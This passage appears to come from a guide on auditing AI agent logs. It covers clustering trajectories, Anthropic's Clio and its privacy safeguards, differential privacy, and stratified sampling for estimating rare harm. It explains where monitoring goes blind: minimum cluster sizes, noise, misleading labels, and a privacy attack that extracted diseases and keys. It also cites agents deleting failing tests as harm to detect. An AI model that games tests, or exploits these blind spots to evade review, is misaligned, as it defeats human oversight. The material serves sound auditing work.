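K-means assigns every item to its nearest center, so a lone unusual trajectory normally ends up in a large cluster, where it looks like any other member. Dar's system has two shortcuts for large datasets that make this more likely. It can compute the centers from a subsample, which may contain none of the rare cases. It also assigns new steps to the nearest existing center, so a new kind of behavior would get an existing label.

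K-means can put an item in a cluster of its own if it is far enough from the rest. In *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), k-means divided 98 answers from an access-control agent into clusters of 58 and 37, and three clusters with one answer each. The paper treats these three as negligible, but an auditor should read them, since three answers take little time to read and nothing else in the data resembles them.

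**Hierarchical clustering** usually starts with each trajectory in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The result is a tree, which the auditor can cut at any level to get more or fewer clusters. A simple version compares every pair of trajectories, which is about five billion pairs for 100,000 trajectories.

The treatment of a lone trajectory depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between clusters. If it uses the average distance between their members, an isolated trajectory tends to stay alone until late in the process, and a cut below that point shows it as a cluster of one. Ward's method, a common alternative, merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance within clusters. For clusters of sizes a and b whose centers are a distance d apart, the increase is

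ab / (a + b) × d²

Merging one trajectory into a cluster of 1,000 at distance d increases the within-cluster sum of squares by about d², while merging two clusters of 1,000 at the same distance increases it by 500 d². The lone trajectory would have to be about 22 times as far away as the second large cluster for the increases to be equal. Ward's method therefore tends to merge isolated cases into larger clusters early.

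**HDBSCAN** looks for regions where items are densely packed. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, but the auditor sets a minimum cluster size. hdbscan, the documentation of a widely used version, divides the procedure into five steps:

1. Measure how far each item is from its near neighbors, and stretch the distances around isolated items.
2. Connect all the items with the shortest possible network of links.
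3. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the network breaks into smaller and smaller groups.
4. Ignore any piece that is below the minimum size when it breaks off.
5. Keep the clusters that survive over the widest range of densities.

HDBSCAN labels everything outside these clusters as noise, which will probably include any lone unusual trajectory. The documentation for scikit-learn, a standard software library, lists outlier removal among the algorithm's uses. Removing outliers makes sense when the goal is clean clusters, but in an audit the noise may contain the most important cases. The auditor should treat the noise as a separate stratum and read a random sample from it. Otherwise those trajectories have no chance of being selected.

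OpenAI's example shows how the usual settings can work against a search for rare harm. It clusters only runs that already have a failure, a review or a low grade, sets the minimum cluster size at 24, and ranks clusters by a score that combines frequency and severity, leaving out noise. These choices help a team decide which common problem to fix first. In the running example, however, the 20 unknown episodes would be too few to form their own cluster, even if they were nearly identical. If no earlier check had flagged them, they would not enter the analysis at all.

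### How many clusters

A small harmful pattern is hard to find in a large group if the auditor uses too few clusters, but if there are too many, each cluster gets few reviews or none. Suppose the 20 unknown episodes resemble one another and are all among the routine code edits, and the auditor divides the 500 reviews equally between clusters. The table uses invented cluster sizes.

| Number of clusters | Reviews per cluster | Size of the cluster containing the 20 episodes | Chance of reading at least one |
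|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 70,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 250 | 2 | 100 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 1 in every tenth cluster | 20 | 10% |

Simple random sampling would give a 9.5% chance of reviewing at least one of the 20 episodes. With four clusters the chance is lower, because code edits make up 70% of the frame but get only a quarter of the reviews. With 5,000 clusters, the episodes have a cluster to themselves, but the auditor can open only one cluster in ten. The improvement at intermediate numbers of clusters depends on the episodes being alike. If their summaries look like those of ordinary code edits, finer clustering will not group them together.

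Standard rules for choosing k do not account for the review budget. The elbow rule, which *Semantic Feature Analysis* uses, increases k until adding clusters barely reduces the total squared distance. A group of 20 trajectories among 100,000 hardly affects that total, so the rule may stop long before the group gets its own cluster. HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is no easier to set. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the best value ranged from 2 to 256 across three datasets.

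Dar suggests starting with roughly 8 to 30 clusters, depending on the size and variety of the data, then examining each one. A cluster that contains a large share of the records usually mixes several behaviors and needs splitting, and two clusters with nearly the same center may need merging. Dar also prefers a few clear clusters to a scheme that forces every step into a cluster. An auditor can follow this advice as long as the unassigned records stay in the sampling frame.

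### Naming the clusters

An AI model usually labels each cluster after reading a few of its members. In the simplest version of Dar's system, the model sees only members near the cluster's center and nothing from other clusters. The label then describes typical members and may be wrong about the rest. For example, "Fixing failing tests" would be a reasonable name for a cluster in which 95% of the agents corrected the code and 5% deleted the test. An auditor who skipped the cluster because its name sounded harmless would miss the deletions.

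Dar's more careful procedure also looks at members far from the center and a varied selection of members. It names all the clusters together so that the differences between them are clear. OpenAI's example also lists words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others, which helps readers quickly notice when a cluster is really about one customer or codebase.

A description that fits a cluster can still mislead. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use slice discovery tools, found that a description could fit most images in a slice even though the model did not do badly on all images that matched it. People who saw the same slice also formed different ideas about what was wrong. An auditor should therefore treat a cluster's label as a guess, and draw no conclusions about harm until someone has read its transcripts.

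### Checking the clusters

Poor clusters fail to improve the precision of a prevalence estimate from a properly weighted stratified sample, but they do not bias it. They do more harm when the auditor uses them to decide which trajectories to skip. The auditor can use four checks to judge how far to trust the clusters.

**Repeat the clustering.** The auditor can run the algorithm again with another random seed or embedding and compare the results. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) runs k-means with five seeds and averages the scores, but an auditor needs to know where the runs disagree. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of items that two clusterings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. Because some agreement occurs by chance, statisticians usually adjust it:

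(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If one run sorts the twelve invented trajectories from the first section into two clusters of six, and a second run moves one trajectory to the other cluster, the two runs agree on 55 of the 66 pairs, or 83%. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Correcting for this gives an adjusted index of 0.66, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

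Large clusters dominate this index. If 20 trajectories out of 100,000 scatter in the second run, the index barely changes, so the auditor should check separately whether the members of each small cluster stay together. Stability also does not prove that the clusters reflect conduct, since the web shop and the weather model might separate perfectly every time.

Auditors can compare the clusters with known fields, such as the codebase. OpenAI's example does this by calculating lift, which is how common a cluster is within one category of trajectories divided by how common it is overall. In the two-codebase example, the shop cluster contains all the shop trajectories and 60% of all trajectories, so its lift for the shop is 1.67. A cluster of trajectories in which the agent deleted tests would contain 5% of the shop trajectories and 5% of all trajectories, so its lift would be 1. High lift for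 one codebase suggests that the cluster reflects subject matter, though some misbehavior may occur in only one codebase.

To estimate what share of a cluster's members fit its label, an auditor has to read a random selection, because members near the center make the cluster look more uniform than it is and members at the edge make it look less uniform. If 20 random members all fit, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the cluster doesn't fit, so the cluster could still contain a good deal of undetected harm. Jiang and colleagues automate a related check by giving an AI model only the cluster descriptions, asking it to assign each text to one of them, and counting how many texts it assigns to their original cluster. When the mathematics solutions were clustered using the standard embedding, the model correctly reassigned 98% of the texts in the cluster about counting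 objects but only 42% of those in the cluster about time, distance and speed.

An auditor can test the grouping by adding trajectories with known misbehavior, running the whole procedure, and checking which groups they end up in. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of test for a different task, which was to find unexpected combinations of features in texts. They hid 10 artificial texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

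Suppose 15 of 20 planted cases land in one cluster of 400 trajectories. A trajectory drawn at random from that cluster is then nearly 190 times as likely to be a planted case as one drawn from the whole frame of 100,000. If the cases are instead spread across clusters in proportion to cluster size, clustering does not help find this kind of harm. The planted cases should come from several codebases and have different writing styles, or they may be grouped by codebase or style instead of by the harm. Some should have their harmful step in the middle of a long run, to test whether the summary includes it. The auditor must remove all the planted cases before estimating prevalence, and a good result applies only to harm that resembles them.

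## Clustering usage without reading private logs

Someone has to read some of the transcripts in the clusters to check whether the clusters reflect conduct. A company that runs agents on its own work can usually allow this, but a provider whose agents work for the public may not be able to, because the transcripts contain its customers' personal and business secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists further obstacles to studying how people use an AI assistant: reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material, published usage data could help competitors, and people send millions of messages a day.

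Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. AI models read users' conversations, and human analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. An auditor can learn a good deal this way from logs that no person may read, but the rules that protect users' privacy also hide some kinds of harm.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Clio follows the usual steps of summarizing, embedding, clustering and labeling. It starts by extracting attributes of each conversation, called facets. A script computes simple facets, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. The answer can also be a rating, such as how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.

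Clio then embeds the answers to one open-ended question and groups them with k-means. The wording of the question determines which conversations count as similar, so an auditor would need to ask about the agent's conduct as well as the topic. A large dataset can have thousands of clusters, but Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because people coordinating abuse could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

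A larger model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the description captures what distinguishes the cluster.

Finally, a model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighboring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best category, and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until only a few dozen categories remain at the top. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and ordinary hierarchical clustering for this step and found the results worse.

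### Four privacy layers

Clio has four safeguards against revealing who said what:

1. The model that summarizes a conversation has instructions to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes a cluster has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model rates each description for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.

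The last check uses a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, 3 means it could narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means it contains nothing identifying. Text that scores 1 or 2 fails. In a test on 1,237 descriptions, about half with invented private details added, the checker was right 98% of the time.

Tamkin and colleagues used the same checker to measure how much private information survives each stage. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts failed, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. (A table in their appendix gives the sample size as 25,000.) The last figure is less conclusive than the sample size suggests, because each description covers many conversations. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size they assume when estimating costs, 5,000 conversations would make about 50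 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 50 descriptions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, even if the checker makes no mistakes.

### Accuracy and cost

To test the clustering on conversations with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's assistant, generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio summarized and clustered them without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 categories of harmful subjects. The team attributes the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or handle such material, and partly to overlap between the categories.

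For an audit, 84% is probably the more relevant figure, but both tests cover broad topics with about 1,000 conversations each. They do not measure whether Clio would separate 20 unusual conversations from the rest.

People also checked the separate stages on real data. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The summary errors were mainly in long conversations with several topics, where the summaries sometimes left out some requests. Agent transcripts are much longer, so this problem is likely to be worse for them.

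The estimated cost of a run on 100,000 conversations was $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarizing them. This assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At the same prices, a run on agent trajectories of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500, still much less than paying people to read them.

### What a minimum cluster size hides

The second privacy layer makes rare harm harder to find. Suppose the company in the running example applies Clio to its 100,000 trajectories and drops every cluster with fewer than 50 accounts. Suppose also that each kind of harm forms its own cluster, which is the best case for clustering. The table shows what an analyst would see, depending on how many accounts are involved in the harm.

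| Harm | Episodes | Accounts | Cluster visible | Chance that 500 random reviews include a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful permission changes, one per account | 400 | 400 | Yes | 87% |
| Harmful permission changes, all from one account | 400 | 1 | No | 87% |
| Unknown harm, one episode per account | 20 | 20 | No | 9.5% |
| Unknown harm, all from one account | 20 | 1 | No | 9.5% |

A single account could be responsible for more than half of the known harm and still not appear in any visible cluster. An analyst who counted harm in the visible clusters would then find at most 330 of the 730 episodes, and weighting could not make up for the rest. The number of accounts does not affect a random sample, but someone must be allowed to read the sampled logs.

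Lowering the minimum to 20 accounts would reveal the third case in the table, but harm confined to one account would stay hidden unless the company removed the minimum.

The rule also limits how rare a pattern an analyst can see. If each account contributes one conversation, the pattern's share of the data must be at least the minimum number of accounts divided by the number of conversations. With a minimum of 50 accounts, this is 0.05% of 100,000 conversations or 0.02% of 250,000. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of ChatGPT use that published only results aggregated over 100 users, a threshold that would double these percentages.

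Anthropic merges some small clusters into larger ones rather than dropping them, but this may not make the harm visible. Suppose the 20 unknown episodes end up in a merged cluster of 1,000 trajectories. The model that writes the description receives 50 random summaries, and there is about a 65% chance that at least one comes from the 20. Even then, it has instructions to choose a name that fits most of the summaries, not just one or two.

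Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

### Safety runs with fewer privacy rules

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to look for policy violations, with no minimum cluster size and no automated privacy check on the cluster descriptions. The company restricts access to the results, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* and the original Clio paper.

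| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Automated check of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results can lead back to an account | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorized staff |
| Who can read the conversations | Nobody | Designated safety staff, for flagged cases |

Safety runs have found abuse that was invisible in individual conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. Another cluster contained sexual role-play requests from many accounts with an identical, complex prompt structure, and a third led to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. A reviewer reading a random sample could have seen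 several of the keyword requests and found nothing wrong. Clustering has an advantage over reading transcripts one by one when the harm is a pattern across accounts.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse, such as after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and before the US elections that year. For the elections, a model first picked out conversations about US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Staff then reviewed the clusters and followed up suspicious ones with further runs and some manual reading. Staff do not ban accounts automatically based on their cluster, since a cluster can include innocent users.

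Clusters can also reveal an automatic safety classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was. For every cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The ratings and flags broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the team looked at the clusters where the two measures differed.

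The team found false alarms where the classifiers flagged many conversations that Claude rated as harmless, including requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also found misses where Claude rated many conversations as harmful that the classifiers had not flagged. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they caught only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

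This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. In a separate check, people ranked 200 conversations in a similar order to Claude (a rank correlation of 0.84), which supports using the method to compare clusters. But the comparison would not reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

### Studies of coding agents

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied Clio to more than four million conversations to learn which economic tasks people do with Claude. The company has since used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each.

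In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. One group, the evaluation organization METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations to estimate how much time the agent saves. The outside researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that company staff reviewed every cluster before sharing the results and altered or removed 1.8% of METR's clusters, mostly to avoid publicizing ways around Anthropic's safeguards. The studies left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its programming interface, so agents that companies build on Claude were not sampled.

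The appendix warns anyone auditing agent behavior that the 3% error rate for cluster membership comes from questions about the topic of a conversation. Nobody had validated questions that ask Claude to judge how a model behaved. If researchers ask Claude for a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Anthropic advises them to allow the answer "nothing notable" or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

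Cluster names also tend to overstate harm, partly because the model is prompted to describe harmful behavior clearly. For example, agreeing with the user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy." This helps draw attention to possible problems, but it makes a cluster's size a poor estimate of prevalence. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

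Errors like these are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the clusters against the original texts. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. An auditor who can read only public or synthetic transcripts should expect the same problem. Even a small random sample of the private conversations, read by authorized staff, would be a better test.

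### Whether cluster descriptions leak private facts

Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on a copy they built. They added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to learn each patient's disease from the cluster descriptions. The attacker in their experiment knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data.

Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease 22% of the time. With the cluster descriptions, the simplest attack succeeded in 34% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models and in 71% when it ran on Qwen models. An attacker that answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease gave an answer in 17% of cases with Claude models, and every answer was correct. In a smaller test on coding requests written from a template, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 conversations.

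Larger datasets gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models, the share of patients whose disease leaked fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

The automated privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best score. Its 98% accuracy in Anthropic's own test is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches this kind of leak. That test included obvious identifiers such as names and addresses, whereas here the private fact came with an age, a gender and some symptoms, each of which looks harmless alone.

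Anthropic commissioned a separate audit of the clusters it released in 2026. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. They worked only from the published results, so they did not test an attack that plants conversations in the data. Anthropic considers that attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to send the conversations in the right weeks, and the conversations would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance.

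The experiment probably overstates the risk from a typical published study, which has far more data and a human check. But it shows that an auditor should not rely on a model to certify that descriptions are safe to share. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will improve privacy but also hide harm that involves fewer users than the new minimum.

### Differential privacy

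Clio's safeguards depend on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any result. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of possible results E and every two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Procedures usually meet the requirement by adding random noise to counts.

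The definition limits what an auditor can learn about a single episode. Suppose a private report raises an alarm 1% of the time when the logs contain no harmful episode. If ε is 1, adding one harmful episode can raise the alarm probability to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. Better clustering or models cannot raise this limit, because a report that reliably revealed the episode would also reveal that it was in the data. If ε is 4, the limit is about 55%, but the privacy guarantee is much weaker.

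Several similar episodes can have a larger combined effect, so differential privacy does allow an auditor to see common patterns. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a differentially private system on the model of Clio. Urania works as follows:

1. It compiles a list of about 200 keywords, using only words that appear in enough conversations.
2. It clusters the conversations with a version of k-means that adds noise to the cluster centers.
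3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a minimum.
4. A model picks up to five keywords from the list for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts.
5. A model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The first step shows how rare harm drops out. To enter the list, a word's count plus noise has to exceed a threshold. If each conversation can contribute m words, the threshold is

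(1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up, where ε′ = ε/m and δ′ = δ/m

With five words per conversation, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the threshold is 55. If the 20 unknown episodes in the running example all share a word that appears nowhere else, the noise would have to add at least 36 to the word's count for it to pass, which has a probability of about 0.04%. A word that appears in 80 conversations would pass more than 99% of the time, but it would still have to be among the final 200 that a model keeps.

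Liu and colleagues measured the loss of detail by checking what share of the topics from a non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. At their weakest privacy setting, with a total ε of 16 for the clustering and counting steps, Urania covered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 clusters. At the strongest, with an ε of 4, it covered 8% and produced about 300. The weakest setting offers little formal protection because it lets the probability of a result change by a factor of nearly nine million.

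The descriptions also become vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." AI judges still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because broad labels sound comprehensive. An auditor looking for specific misbehavior would probably prefer the more specific descriptions.

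Some evidence suggests that the noise protects users in practice. Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the descriptions whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. They scored 0.58 against the non-private system and 0.53 against Urania, where guessing would score 0.5. With only 200 runs for each, a gap this small could be due to chance. Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test. With Claude models, when their attack returned a disease, it was right every time against Clio but only 48% of the time against Urania, even with ε at 25, a very weak privacy setting.

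Google researchers have since used Urania to study real requests to generate and edit images, which they were not allowed to view (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026). In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the lost detail. Their system starts from the analyst's list of questions. Where a category is too rare to pass the privacy threshold, a model proposes likely categories from general knowledge. The system then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. On WildChat, it answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier private method. This could help an auditor estimate the rate of a known misbehavior, but a model is unlikely to propose a category for harm that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues leave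 out questions about individual records, which they consider inherently less compatible with privacy.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, although many users have several. This weakens privacy for heavy users, but 400 harmful episodes from one account could still show up as a cluster. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. A system that did this with a small ε would almost completely hide the account with 400 harmful episodes, as Clio's minimum number of accounts per cluster does now.

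## Choosing how many trajectories to review from each cluster

An auditor who can review trajectories from every cluster has to decide how many to review from each. If the auditor samples randomly within each cluster and weights the results by cluster size, any fixed division of reviews that includes every cluster gives an unbiased estimate of prevalence. The division does affect the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error. For the known misbehavior in the running example, the best division gives a standard error about two-thirds that of a simple random sample.

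### The stratified estimate

Suppose cluster h contains Nₕ of the N trajectories in the frame. The auditor reads nₕ of them, drawn at random, and finds xₕ harmful episodes. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, weights each cluster's rate by the cluster's share of the frame, Wₕ = Nₕ/N, and adds the results:

estimated prevalence = Σ Wₕ × (xₕ/nₕ)

For example, an auditor reads 200 code edits, 127 data analyses, 101 deployments and 72 permission changes, and finds 0, 1, 2 and 14 harmful episodes. The estimate is

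0.7 × 0/200 + 0.2 × 1/127 + 0.08 × 2/101 + 0.02 × 14/72 = 0.70%

The true prevalence is 0.73%. In this sample, 17 of 500 episodes are harmful, a raw share of 3.4%. That is nearly five times the true prevalence because the auditor read so many permission changes.

Draws in different clusters are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ

Here Sₕ² is the variance within cluster h. For a yes-or-no outcome it is almost exactly pₕ(1 − pₕ), where pₕ is the cluster's harm rate. The factor in brackets matters only when the auditor reads a large part of a cluster. The formula does not include differences between clusters, so if every cluster were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, one review from each would give the exact prevalence.

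Poor clusters do not bias this estimate, so the strata can come from an unreliable source. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped AI models' answers by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was often far from the true accuracy, but the method used it only to divide the answers into strata.

The table applies the variance formula to the running example, using the true harm rates, which a real auditor would not know.

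| Plan | Code edits | Data analyses | Deployments | Permission changes | Standard error (percentage points) | Design effect | Average number of harmful episodes read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 350 | about 100 | about 40 | about 10 | 0.38 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Proportional | 350 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 28 |
| Neyman | 200 | 127 | 101 | 72 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 17 |

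Equal allocation finds the largest number of harmful episodes, 28 on average, but it is not the most precise plan. Most of those episodes are permission changes, and the auditor learns less about the other 98% of the frame.

### Why proportional allocation gains little

Proportional allocation makes each cluster's share of the reviews equal to its share of the frame. In the running example, this lowers the standard error only from 0.38 to 0.36 percentage points, even though permission changes are 200 times as likely to be harmful as code edits.

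In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, a paper about rare events in stock prices, Singh (2026) describes simple random sampling as proportional allocation in which chance sets the number drawn from each stratum. A simple random sample of 500 contains ten permission changes on average, but it could easily contain five or fifteen. Proportional allocation removes that source of error by fixing the number at ten. A larger source of error remains, because the number of harmful episodes among those ten could still be zero or four.

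The variance of a single random review splits into the same two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ) + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²

Proportional allocation removes the last term, which measures the differences between clusters. In the running example, that term is 11% of the total. It is small because it consists of squared differences between rates, and nearly all the rates are tiny. Even if all the harm were in one cluster with a harm rate of q, the design effect would be (1 − q)/(1 − p), or roughly 1 − q, so about half of that cluster's trajectories would have to be harmful to halve the variance.

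Proportional allocation does much better with quantities that differ greatly in size. Cochran estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities as one stratum. The standard error is about 2.4 million people under simple random sampling and 1.4 million under proportional allocation. Taking 12 cities from each stratum lowers it to 1.0 million, because the large cities vary far more than the small ones.

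Proportional allocation brings a small gain, but it is a safe choice when an audit has several purposes. Every trajectory has practically the same chance of being sampled, so the share of the sample that shows any given misbehavior directly estimates the share among all trajectories. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, recommended proportional allocation for surveys whose questions are not yet known when the sample is drawn.

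### Neyman allocation

Neyman's paper also shows how to do better when the auditor has one question and some idea of how the strata vary. The part of the variance that depends on the allocation is

V = Σ (WₕSₕ)²/nₕ

and the nₕ must add up to n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Cochran's textbook uses for the proof,

[Σ (WₕSₕ)²/nₕ] × [Σ nₕ] ≥ (Σ WₕSₕ)²

The right-hand side does not depend on the allocation. V therefore cannot be less than (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n, and it reaches this minimum only when the numbers of reviews are proportional to WₕSₕ:

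nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₕSₕ

A cluster should get more reviews if it is large or if its members differ from one another. When harm is rare, Sₕ, the standard deviation within cluster h, is close to the square root of the harm rate, so a cluster with 100 times the harm rate of another cluster of the same size needs only about ten times as many reviews.

| Behavior cluster | Wₕ | Sₕ | WₕSₕ | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
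| Routine code edits | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.0221 | 200 |
| Data analyses | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.0141 | 127 |
| Deployments | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.0112 | 101 |
| Permission changes | 0.02 | 0.400 | 0.0080 | 72 |

The resulting standard error is 0.25 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,180 reviews to match it.

Code edits still receive the most reviews, although only one in a thousand is harmful, because they make up 70% of the frame. A small error in their estimated harm rate therefore has a large effect on the overall estimate.

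An auditor can also build the allocation one review at a time. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more review in cluster h lowers V by (WₕSₕ)²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]. Always adding the next review where this reduction is largest gives the whole-number allocation with the lowest V.

If transcripts in some clusters take longer to review, Cochran divides WₕSₕ by the square root of the time per review. A cluster whose transcripts take four times as long should get half as many reviews as it otherwise would, relative to the others.

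The benefit of unequal allocation varies a good deal between applications. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation, so the extra effort gained almost nothing. Equal allocation gave an error of 4.56 points because it took reviews away from a few large confidence groups that held most of the answers and still contained many mistakes. In the running example, equal allocation does well only because the largest cluster has so little harm, which an auditor can't count on in advance.

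*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds moderate savings when people review a sample of the outputs that an AI judge has already scored. Varying the sampling rate between two strata reduced human reviews by up to 12.9%. The largest reduction came when the judge predicted human ratings far better in one stratum than in the other.

### The margin of error after a clean cluster

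After the review, the auditor must estimate the standard error from the sample, because the true harm rates are still unknown. Cochran's formula replaces each Sₕ² with the variance among the cluster's reviewed trajectories, which requires at least two reviews per cluster. When harm is rare, the resulting estimate is often too small.

In the sample described above, which contained 17 harmful episodes, all 200 code edits were harmless. Their estimated variance is therefore zero, and the estimated overall standard error is 0.21 percentage points. The true standard error is 0.25 points, and code edits account for 40% of the true variance. This problem is typical, because a random sample of 200 code edits has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

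The auditor found no harm in 200 reviewed code edits, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate in that cluster is 1.5%. At that rate, the cluster would contain about 1,000 harmful trajectories, more than the roughly 700 the auditor estimated for the whole frame. An audit report should give this limit for each large cluster where reviewers found no harm, alongside the overall estimate.

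Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin of error that holds for any population. With 500 reviews under proportional allocation, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. That could be useful for estimating an accuracy of 80%, but it is too wide for estimating a prevalence below 1%.

### When the guessed rates are wrong

Neyman allocation requires the Sₕ, which depend on the harm rates the audit is supposed to measure, so the auditor has to guess the Sₕ from past incidents, an earlier audit or general knowledge.

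The allocation depends mostly on the ratios between the guessed rates. If the auditor guesses every rate at half its true value, the allocation changes from 200, 127, 101 and 72 reviews to 198, 126, 100 and 76. Swapping the rates of two clusters does more damage, but it may not be serious. An auditor who swaps the rates for deployments and permission changes would read 225 deployments and only 20 permission changes, and the standard error would rise to 0.30 percentage points, which is still lower than with a simple random sample.

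The worst mistake is to assume that a large cluster is almost free of harm. Suppose the auditor guesses that only one code edit in 100,000 is harmful, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The formula then assigns 31 reviews to code edits and 469 to the other clusters. The standard error rises to 0.43 percentage points, which is higher than with simple random sampling. About 97% of the time, the auditor finds no harm in the 31 code edits, and the estimate leaves out that cluster's harm. When the auditor finds a harmful episode among them, it counts as about 2,260 episodes and raises the estimated prevalence by 2.3 percentage points.

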